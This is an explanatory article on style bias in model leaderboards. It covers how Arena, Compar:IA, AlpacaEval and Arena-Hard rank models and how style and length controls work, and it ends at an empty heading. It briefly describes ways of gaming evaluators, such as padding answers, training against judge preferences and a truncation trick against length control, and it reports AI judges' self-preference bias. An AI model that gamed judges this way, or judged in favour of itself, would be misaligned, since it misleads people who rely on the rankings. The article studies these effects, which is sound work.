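# Style bias in human-voted and AI-judged leaderboards

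## Human-voted and AI-judged leaderboards, and what style bias means

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models trained to answer questions and follow instructions in conversation. Much of what people ask of them, such as a cover letter, a week's itinerary or an explanation of inflation, has no single correct answer, so a test with an answer key is of little use for ranking them. Leaderboards instead have evaluators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and combine thousands of these choices into a ranking. On a human-voted leaderboard, or arena, the evaluators are members of the public. On an AI-judged leaderboard, the evaluator is a language model, called an AI judge.

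Human voters and AI judges both tend to reward answers that are longer, more formatted and more confident. A model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer its answer, can therefore rise without any gain in substance. It is easier to show that this inflation exists than to work out how much of it comes from AI judges in particular and how much from tastes that human raters also have. That division depends first on how the leaderboards work.

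### From votes to a ranking

The best-known human-voted leaderboard is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena within the research group LMSYS and later became a company, for a time called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names do not count toward the ranking.

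The test varies because users write the prompts and the site matches each model against another anonymous model from its pool. Arena says in its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, that it typically samples public models uniformly but shows new and leading ones more often. It reweights the votes to correct for this imbalance. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

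Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The model gives each competitor *i* a strength β_i and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j))

Only the difference between the two strengths matters. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) describes how to fit the strengths with an ordinary logistic regression. Each vote becomes a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. The regression finds the strengths that best fit the votes. This improves on a raw count of wins because beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one, and two models that never met can still be compared through shared opponents.

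Arena prints the strengths on a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The probability that a voter prefers the higher-rated model's answer is therefore 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). The company released its ranking code in December 2025 with the announcement *Arena-Rank*. The code's sample output rated Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1124 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1061, and that 63-point gap gives Pro a 59% chance of being preferred. The fourth and ninth models on the same list were only 12 points apart, which gives the fourth a 52% chance against the ninth. Such small differences are one reason Arena now prints a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position. They also mean that a small, steady preference for some surface feature could move a model several places.

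### Fixed prompts and an AI judge

Human votes are expensive and slow to collect. For AlpacaEval, an AI-judged leaderboard, a thousand comparisons by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk cost $300 and took about ten hours, by its developers' estimate. Its original GPT-4 judge made the same number for under $14 in 24 minutes.

AlpacaEval gives every model the same roughly 800 instructions and compares its answers with a fixed set of baseline answers. In version 2.0, the baseline answers come from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, which also acts as the judge. The software randomizes the order of the two answers because a judge may favor whichever comes first. The win rate is the judge's average preference for the model over all the instructions, and 50% means parity with the baseline.

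Arena-Hard's prompts come from the human-voted board. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users and grouped them into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt on qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge. After discarding the low-scoring prompts and topics, the developers sampled two prompts from each of 250 topics, for 500 in total. The judge (GPT-4 Turbo by default) compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4. It writes its own solution first and then rates the pair on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a Bradley–Terry fit converts the resulting 1,000 judgments for each model into a win rate against the baseline.

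MT-Bench is older and smaller. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 160 prompts per model. In the usual setup, GPT-4 grades each answer out of ten without comparing it to another model's.

How much a model gains from a change of style depends on its opponents. When models are compared with a fixed baseline such as GPT-4 Turbo, a model made wordier than the baseline gets whatever advantage length brings in nearly every comparison, and that advantage lasts. On Arena, the advantage shrinks as rival models also become wordier, because scores there depend only on differences between current competitors.

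### The four leaderboards in late 2026

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models almost daily through October 26, 2026, along with changes to the method. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. Human votes, too, can depend on things unrelated to an answer's quality: voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model used in the earlier turns had an advantage. Arena added a term for each effect to the regression.

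Arena also publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. This correction estimates scores with differences in length and formatting held at zero, as Arena described in April 2026. Arena does not name the current default in its FAQ or policy page. According to its changelog, it switched the search board back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 while it studied style effects in search, which implies that style control was already the default for text.

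The human-voted leaderboard no longer relies only on human votes. In 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, a reward model (a model that scores answers) trained on millions of Arena votes. AutoEval compares a newly launched model's answers with others on real user prompts and casts proxy votes, which Arena labels as such until enough people have voted. Arena reports that AutoEval's text version predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose AI judges such as GPT-5, and that its rankings correlate with the live ones at above 0.98.

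The AI-judged boards look more dated. According to its documentation, AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, nearly three years after that model's release. It is unclear whether anyone still adds new models to the board. Its default score is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a third-party summary of Arena-Hard, describes a version 2.0 with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and support for style control. Those judges are well behind the models that Arena was adding in October 2026. MT-Bench can be run with FastChat or newer software, according to an October 2025 comparison of evaluation tools by OpenEuroLLM. But LMArena wrote in December 2025 that it had not maintained FastChat, the code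 repository behind its early leaderboards, since becoming a company.

### When a preference for style is a bias

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One model answers, "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Another adds a heading ("The Perfect Soft-Boiled Egg"), splits the same advice into four numbered steps with **six minutes** in bold, and ends by wishing the user a lovely breakfast. The two answers have nearly the same content but differ in style, which includes length, headings, bold type, lists, and tone. If the second answer said "twelve" instead of "six", its style would be unchanged but its advice would be wrong, and an evaluator who still preferred it would be letting presentation outweigh content.

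In the first version of the example, a preference for the second answer is defensible. Numbered steps are easy to follow at a stove, and a beginner may not know that the water should boil before the egg goes in. Longer answers are often more complete. Discussing their own analysis of Arena votes, Li and colleagues note that a model that reasons through a problem step by step will write more and also be right more often, so a regression on votes cannot fully separate length from quality. Arena goes further and holds that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", since formatting and prose are part of communicating well. It worries, however, that a stylish answer may hide plain errors.

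Style bias is therefore only the weight an evaluator gives to surface features beyond what those features add to the answer's worth. Applying this definition requires a way to estimate what the answer is worth, and researchers use at least three.

Crowd opinion is the cheapest standard for measuring a judge's bias. AlpacaEval's developers collected four crowd workers' verdicts on each of about 650 pairs of answers and defined a judge's bias as how often its usual verdict differs from the usual human one. Their original GPT-4 judge scored 28%, while humans scored zero by definition. This measure will not detect a bias that the judge and the crowd share, such as overrating long answers, and the developers warn that crowd workers often favor style over factuality. The same problem affects the claim most often used to promote AI-judged boards, that they correlate highly with Arena, because a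 judge that reproduced every weakness of Arena's voters would correlate perfectly.

Expert opinion is a more demanding standard, because someone who knows the subject can see when a fuller answer is padded or mistaken. But expert evaluation is slow and expensive. Li and colleagues call it ideal for prompts as hard as those in Arena-Hard, but use an AI judge because of the cost.

A third standard is factual correctness, which Arena has taken into account in an optional ranking since July 2026. Software extracts the checkable claims from each answer, search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer with the higher average wins that battle on factuality. Across about 130,000 text battles, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality scores and their human-preference scores. Most of the models that people liked best lost points as Arena gave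 factuality more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply, so whether a model's popularity looks deserved depends on the standard used.

Factual accuracy is also only part of an answer's quality, since an answer that makes no claims contains no false ones. Arena acknowledges in its help page *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) that its checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful. It gives factuality a 25% weight in the score. The checkers are also AI systems, though Arena calibrates them on verified annotations.

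Research on self-preference, the tendency of AI judges to favor their own answers, has run into the same difficulty. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) uses human evaluations as the standard and gives an example in which GPT-4 chose its own answer although people preferred one from Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model. Measured against human preferences, the effect can look large. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. But a strong judge may also write better answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, object that comparing the scores a judge gives itself with those it gives others mixes bias with quality, so they use "gold" judgments as a measure of quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, raise the same doubt about stronger models in particular,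 and note that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, where it is difficult to resolve. The same problem arises with length and formatting, since a judge that picks the longer answer may be biased or may be choosing the better answer.

### Three explanations for an inflated win rate

Suppose a model's answers become longer and neater while their content stays the same, and the model's win rate on an AI-judged leaderboard rises. There are three main explanations for this.

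One possibility is that the AI judge has its own style bias and gives length or formatting more weight than people reading the same answers would. Replacing the judge with human voters would then remove much of the inflation.

Another possibility is that the judge shares its bias with human raters. This would not be surprising, since language models learn from human-written text and developers commonly train chat models on human preferences. AutoEval is the clearest case because Arena trained it to reproduce human votes, including whatever those voters overvalue. If humans and the judge share the bias, switching to human voters changes little, and it would be a mistake to blame the inflation on AI judging.

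The remaining explanation is that optimization magnifies a bias that started small, whether in people or in the judge. Suppose evaluators choosing between two equally good answers pick the one with a bulleted list 55% of the time. This hardly matters across ordinary answers, where lists appear on both sides. But if a developer trains a model to use a list every time and its opponents never do, the 55% preference is worth about 35 points on Arena's scale under the Bradley–Terry formula, more than half the gap between the two Gemini models above. A developer can get such a result by training on an evaluator's preferences, or by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Arena allows companies to test multiple unreleased variants.

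More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and no single kind of study separates them. Researchers can distinguish an AI judge's own bias from one it shares with people only by having both evaluate the same answers. Even then, the longer answers might win because they are better, so experiments that edit only the style are also needed. Neither method shows what happens when a developer optimizes against the evaluator for thousands of training steps.

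## What human votes reward on public arenas

Longer and more formatted answers win on public arenas, and because people cast the votes there, an AI judge cannot be the cause. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked visitors at a research conference and online to compare ten chat models that AI agents had trained, along with NVIDIA's own version of the same model. In the 999 comparisons where the answers differed in length and the voter picked a winner, the longer answer won 72% of the time. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

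Voters may like length for its own sake, or the better models may simply write more. About a fifth of the answers from the lowest-rated model in this first round were under 150 characters, or one or two sentences, and voters may have marked it down for leaving things out. Win counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How style control works

Most arenas that try to separate style from substance use style control. The method comes from *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 LMSYS post by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang that also explains Arena's ranking regression. They wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than many users expected from using it.

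Style control adds a term for each style feature to the Bradley–Terry formula, which otherwise contains only the two models' strengths, β_A and β_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γₖzₖ))

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ, a style coefficient, measures how strongly votes follow that difference. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together from the votes. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

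For length, the starting point is a relative difference:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Suppose one answer has 520 tokens and the other 500. The relative difference is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. If the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, the gap is still 20 tokens but the relative difference is 20/60, or about 0.33. This fits the impression of a reader, who would hardly notice the first gap but would see that one answer in the second pair is twice as long. The same formula applies to the other three features. The last step is to standardize each relative difference, so that one unit of z is one standard deviation across all battles.

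A style coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation difference in a style feature, where the odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length. If two models are equally strong, a one-standard-deviation difference in length multiplies the longer answer's odds by e^0.249, or 1.28, and raises its chance of winning from 50% to 56%. A 43-point lead on Arena's rating scale would have the same effect.

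The regression can distinguish a model's strength from its wordiness because each model's answers vary in length. If a model tends to win more when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's, the length coefficient captures that pattern. β then estimates how the model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting. According to Huang and colleagues, this adjusted ranking has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. LMArena built the adjustment into its public ranking code as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model.

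### Length, formatting and tone on Arena

Length had by far the largest coefficient of the four features in the 2024 analysis, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold type to 0.056. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so much of the apparent reward for formatting could equally be a reward for length. The length coefficient hardly changed when formatting was left out.

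After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and the older Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. (Arena lets models with similar scores share a rank.) On hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first.

These shifts depend on each model's style as well as on the coefficients. GPT-4o-mini fell to 8th when only length was controlled and to 11th when only formatting was. Claude 3 Opus rose two places with length controlled and eight with formatting controlled. Length may matter more than formatting in the average vote, but controlling for it has little effect on the rank of a model whose answers are about as long as other models' answers.

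In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the regression after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the tone of each model's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, but people still chose the winners.

Emoji made almost no difference, with a coefficient of −0.004. Tone had a small effect, with coefficients of 0.029 for very positive answers, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for negative ones, compared with 0.238 for length. Raw win rates suggest a larger effect, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these rates don't control for which models wrote the answers, so part of the gap may exist because stronger models were also more cheerful.

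Oddly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for an insult, so tone can be part of doing the task well. With all the controls in place, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Tone is the closest measure in any of these regressions on votes to how confident an answer sounds, so they provide little evidence about whether voters reward confidence.

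### Voters on other platforms

People visit Arena to compare models, which might make them unusual judges. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a chat application where users vote during their conversations. They occasionally see two anonymous answers, one from the model they have been using and one from a rival, and can vote for the one they prefer. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer. Most prompts were ordinary questions and conversation, and 12% were about coding.

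These users favored length too. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. The figures do not add up to 100% because users could also declare a tie.

Scale AI's version of style control uses the plain difference in token count, along with differences in the number of formatting elements and in loading time. All three had positive coefficients, so users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. That would be a fairly clear bias, since waiting does not improve an answer. But models that reason for longer also take longer to respond, and their answers are sometimes better. Scale AI accepts that its regression may have missed such a factor.

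Controlling for style changed the top of the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro led before any style control but fell to fourth once Scale AI controlled for length, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the platform. Controlling for formatting alone lifted OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI had noticed that o3's answers often arrived from OpenAI's servers as plain text, so part of its low rank may have come from how its answers were delivered.

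Voters seem to reward length and formatting on every platform, but the feature they reward most varies by platform. Huang and colleagues used Arena's formula to estimate the coefficients separately for two rounds of voting in October 2026, with 795 and 1,096 votes. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
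| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

In the first round, lists and bold text appeared to matter more than length. In the second, length mattered most and bold text didn't matter at all. The models and questions had changed between rounds, and with so few votes the intervals are wide, so some of the difference is probably chance. It also reflects the fact that long answers usually have more lists and bold text, so a regression can split the credit among these features in several ways that fit the votes about equally well. The effects of style also depend on what people are asking for, and Arena noticed that they differ between search and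 ordinary chat.

The combined effect of style was large in both rounds. In the first round, style control reduced the gap between the best and worst of the ten agent-trained models from 365 points to 208. It also moved NVIDIA's model from 21 points ahead of the best of the ten to one point behind.

### The Compar:IA study

The most detailed analysis of human votes is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which uses the July 2026 data release from Compar:IA, a French platform that works much like Arena. The Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened Compar:IA to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas works for the platform.

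The formatting analysis covers 137,113 French-language battles among 116 models. It includes only votes with a clear winner and excludes models with fewer than 100 battles. In about 11% of conversations, the user kept chatting after the vote, so the analysis measures only the text that was on the screen when the user voted. It also excludes any hidden reasoning stored with the answer.

Their first regression uses five formatting features: bold passages, headers, lists, emoji and code blocks. Their joint regression adds length and seven measures of language, for 13 features in total, and uses the 127,092 battles that had all the measurements. Unlike Arena, they standardized the plain difference between the two answers, such as the number of bold passages in A minus the number in B, so their coefficients are not on the same scale as Arena's.

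The next table shows how much the odds of winning change with a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature. All estimates control for which models wrote the answers. An asterisk marks estimates that could not be distinguished from zero.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
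| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7%* |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8%* | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The +19.0% for bold means that a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text raises the odds of winning an even match from 1 to 1.19. The chance of winning is then 1.19/2.19, or about 54%. In rating points, the advantage is worth 400 × log₁₀(1.19), or about 30 points, which is more than twice the gap between the fourth and ninth models in Arena's sample ranking. A model would need to use that much more bold text than its opponents in every battle to gain the full 30 points. With the joint estimate of +11.0%, the same advantage is worth about 18 points.

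The estimates shrink from left to right because the features overlap. The estimate for headers alone includes whatever headers share with bold text and lists, and adding the other formatting features cuts it by more than half. The association with lists nearly disappears in the joint regression. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore warn against treating any one number as the feature's own contribution. They have more confidence in bold text and vocabulary variety, whose estimates were the most robust to changes in the regression.

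A simple measure of vocabulary variety divides the number of different words in an answer by the total number of words, but this ratio falls as answers get longer and repeat common words. The paper instead averages the ratio over a moving 50-word window, which makes it almost independent of length. Its association with winning survived several checks, including one that left out capitalized words in case names were responsible. The paper does not conclude that voters enjoy a rich vocabulary, because an answer with more specific information would also use a wider range of words. If that is the explanation, vocabulary variety, which has the largest positive estimate in the joint regression, at least partly reflects substance.

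Much of the raw pattern came from differences between models. Without accounting for which model wrote each answer, the joint estimate for bold would be +29.1% instead of +11.0%. Models that use a lot of bold text win more often, but much of their advantage also appears in answers where they use less of it.

Ratings with and without formatting control had a correlation of 0.985, so the overall order barely changed, but some models moved a lot. Mistral Large, a French model, fell from 3rd to 24th, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. With the joint control, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own form of style control by default. On July 27, 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first with it and 47th without it.

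The released data does not identify users, so someone who voted hundreds of times would count as hundreds of independent voters. The reported confidence intervals could therefore be too narrow. Resampling whole weeks of votes gave similar intervals, but this does not fully solve the problem.

### Bias or better answers

All of these studies are observational. The researchers analyzed existing model answers and did not vary an answer's style while keeping its content fixed. Zilinskas and colleagues give two explanations that fit their results. Presentation may sway voters regardless of content, in which case style control removes a bias. Or stronger models may organize their answers more clearly because organization is part of what makes an answer good, in which case style control discards information about quality.

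Some patterns in the French votes favor the second explanation. Among answers of below-median length, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This is what one would expect if voters wanted a complete answer and cared much less about additional text once they had it.

Voters also seem to have rewarded code blocks mainly where they are useful. A one-standard-deviation advantage in code blocks was associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests but 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. This part of the study is exploratory, since simple keyword rules assigned prompts to tasks and put about a third of them in "other".

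Bold text had a positive estimated association with winning in all 14 subjects tested, from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government, although the estimates for the smaller subjects are imprecise. The association was also positive in eight of nine types of task, with translation the exception. The preference for bold text does not appear to depend much on whether the question calls for emphasis, but it need not be irrational, because bold text can help any reader find the main point.

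Benchmarks can partly test whether formatting misleads voters about how capable a model is. If it does, correcting for formatting should bring the human ranking closer to rankings from tests with objective answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their ratings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ratings and 0.703 after formatting control. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so the data are compatible with a small improvement, a small decline or no change. The correlation was slightly lower after formatting control on all seven benchmarks in the study, but none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. Huang and colleagues found a similar result for their ten agent-trained models, where the correlation between human ratings and benchmark progress was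 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

So there is no sign that style control makes a human-voted ranking a better guide to capability. But this doesn't show that voters' preference for formatting is justified. The comparison covers few models, and the index had no matching entry for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved furthest on Compar:IA's public leaderboard. More seriously, the raw ranking could agree well with benchmarks even if voters simply like bold text, as long as the companies that make the strongest models also happen to train them to use it. That agreement would last only until weaker models adopted the same style.

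Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Readers can then see from the gap how much a model's position depends on presentation, and the arena doesn't imply that either ranking is correct.

Bold text was more strongly associated with winning in short conversations than in long ones, which may be a clue to what formatting does for voters. In 89% of the French battles, users voted after a single prompt. In these battles, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% when the user had exchanged several messages with the models. In the joint regression, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The associations for length and vocabulary variety changed much less, and those changes were not distinguishable from chance.

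One interpretation is that voters rely on formatting when they have little other basis for judging. Except on the few arenas that recruit specialists, voters may know little about the subject of their question. After several messages, they have at least seen whether each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different goals or harder questions. These differences, rather than the length of the conversation, may explain why bold text has less effect on their votes. A proposed experiment would settle this by randomly adding or removing formatting while keeping the content the same. If the interpretation is right, the change should affect votes cast after one message more than votes cast after several.

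## What AI judges reward on automatic leaderboards

AI judges also favor longer answers, and a developer can exploit this by adding one sentence to the prompt. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models the AlpacaEval instructions in three ways: unchanged, with a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and with a request for as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% with concise answers and 64.3% with detailed ones. Both times, GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and it compared these answers with its own ordinary answers, which are AlpacaEval's baseline.

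The table gives each win rate, in percent, before and after AlpacaEval's correction for length.

| Model | Concise | Default | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
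| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 both scored about 16% by default. Asking only Claude for detailed answers would have put it more than eight points ahead. Length control reduces Claude's gain from that request from almost nine points to five.

The requests change what the answers contain as well as how long they are, so these swings don't measure style bias alone. A concise answer may leave out something useful. GPT-4 Turbo lost 27 points when asked to be concise and gained only 14 when asked to be detailed. This resembles the French votes, where extra length mattered most among short answers.

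### How length control works

Dubois and colleagues use a logistic regression to predict the judge's preference on each instruction:

P(judge prefers m on x) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

Here m is the model, b is the baseline, x is the instruction, and logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the model's general advantage or disadvantage against the baseline. It corresponds to the difference in strength in the Bradley–Terry formula.

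The middle term represents length. The model's answer is d characters longer than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function maps d/s to a value between −1 and 1. The value is 0.76 when the answer is one standard deviation longer and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer, so the second increase adds much less than the first. The coefficient φ_m measures how strongly the judge's preference depends on length. AlpacaEval estimates it separately for each model, whereas Arena's style control uses one length coefficient for all models.

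The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo is much better at coding than at other tasks, most models will do worse against it on coding instructions, however long their answers are. γ_x represents this difficulty, and ψ_m − ψ_b represents how much it affects the model being evaluated.

To correct a win rate, AlpacaEval sets d to zero. Because tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears, and averaging the remaining predictions over all 805 instructions gives the corrected rate:

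Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 0.8 and an instruction term of zero. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. The total is 0.21, which gives a predicted 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model appeared slightly better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

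As with Arena's style control, the regression can separate length from quality only if the length of the model's answers varies. AlpacaEval also penalizes large values of the length coefficient φ_m, so if a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the regression would attribute most of the length effect to the model term, and the correction would have little effect.

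That penalty partly protects against a trick. A developer could cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that beat the baseline at about the same length. The regression would attribute the losses to brevity and predict that the model would do very well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

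### Agreement with Arena and the claim of gaming

Length control brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both boards. The evidence for this improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (bootstrap p = 0.07).

Arena's voters also favor length, so if they and AlpacaEval's judge had given it the same weight, removing its effect from the judge's scores alone should have made the two rankings less similar. They became more similar, which suggests that length counted for more on AlpacaEval than on Arena. But the boards use different prompts, so this comparison cannot show whether the judge and the voters would disagree about the same answers.

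AlpacaEval's developers did not originally correct for length because human raters showed biases similar to the AI judges' in the data they analyzed. Researchers dispute whether AI judges favor length more than people do. After running the leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues concluded that AI systems could game the judges' biases in ways that human biases probably would not have allowed.

The biggest reported drops in rank after length control were among open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that score well on human preferences. Three of the leading models, all built with an open reward model called PairRM, fell eight places each. One of them, Snorkel's version of Mistral, wrote answers averaging about 2,600 characters, compared with about 2,000 for the baseline, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude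 3 Opus, with answers of about 1,400 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

Dubois and colleagues say only that these results are "consistent with" open models having exploited the judge's length bias. Without human votes on the same answers, the rank changes do not show that people would not have favored them too. The changes also do not show that developers were trying to score well on AlpacaEval. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. Training on such data could make a model wordier even if its developer never looked at the leaderboard.

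### Length and formatting on Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard can correct for formatting as well as length by applying Arena's style control to the judge's verdicts, with much the same four features. Li and colleagues tested this correction by giving three models different instructions about style. The table shows each model's score before and after style control, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Markdown is the plain-text code that produces headings, bold type and lists.

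| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44.5 → 41.7 | 78.6 → 75.5 | 23.1 → 33.2 |
| As much detail as possible | 53.5 → 39.8 | 80.0 → 71.2 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
| As much markdown as possible | 44.9 → 34.9 | 74.5 → 69.3 | 22.0 → 27.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 → 39.9 | 61.7 → 62.5 | 18.0 → 30.4 |
| Chatty | 44.3 → 39.5 | 68.2 → 61.5 | 17.1 → 27.3 |

Asking for detail raised all three raw scores, by nine points for Llama but by less than three for the others. Asking for more markdown left Llama's score almost unchanged and lowered the other two. Forbidding markdown lowered the scores by 5 to 17 points, but the models also wrote shorter answers, so formatting may not account for the whole drop.

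Gemini's chatty answers were about 10% longer than its default ones but scored ten points lower, so the judge evidently did not reward every kind of additional text.

After style control, the default version of each model scored highest, so none of the instructions would have helped a model climb the leaderboard. However, the heavily formatted version of Llama scored almost seven points below its default version. A perfect correction for style would have given both the same score if their answers had the same substance, so either the instruction made the content worse or the regression subtracted too much.

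Across models, style control reduced the Pearson correlation between score and average answer length from 0.364 to 0.193. The rank correlation fell from 0.125 to −0.025. Length was therefore a poor predictor of a model's rank on Arena-Hard even before style control, although it clearly affected Llama in the prompt test.

Li and colleagues also compared Arena-Hard with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts. The rank correlation was 0.967 without style control on either leaderboard and 0.986 with it on both. Differences in how people and GPT-4 Turbo treated style can't have changed the order of these models much.

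### Padding and information

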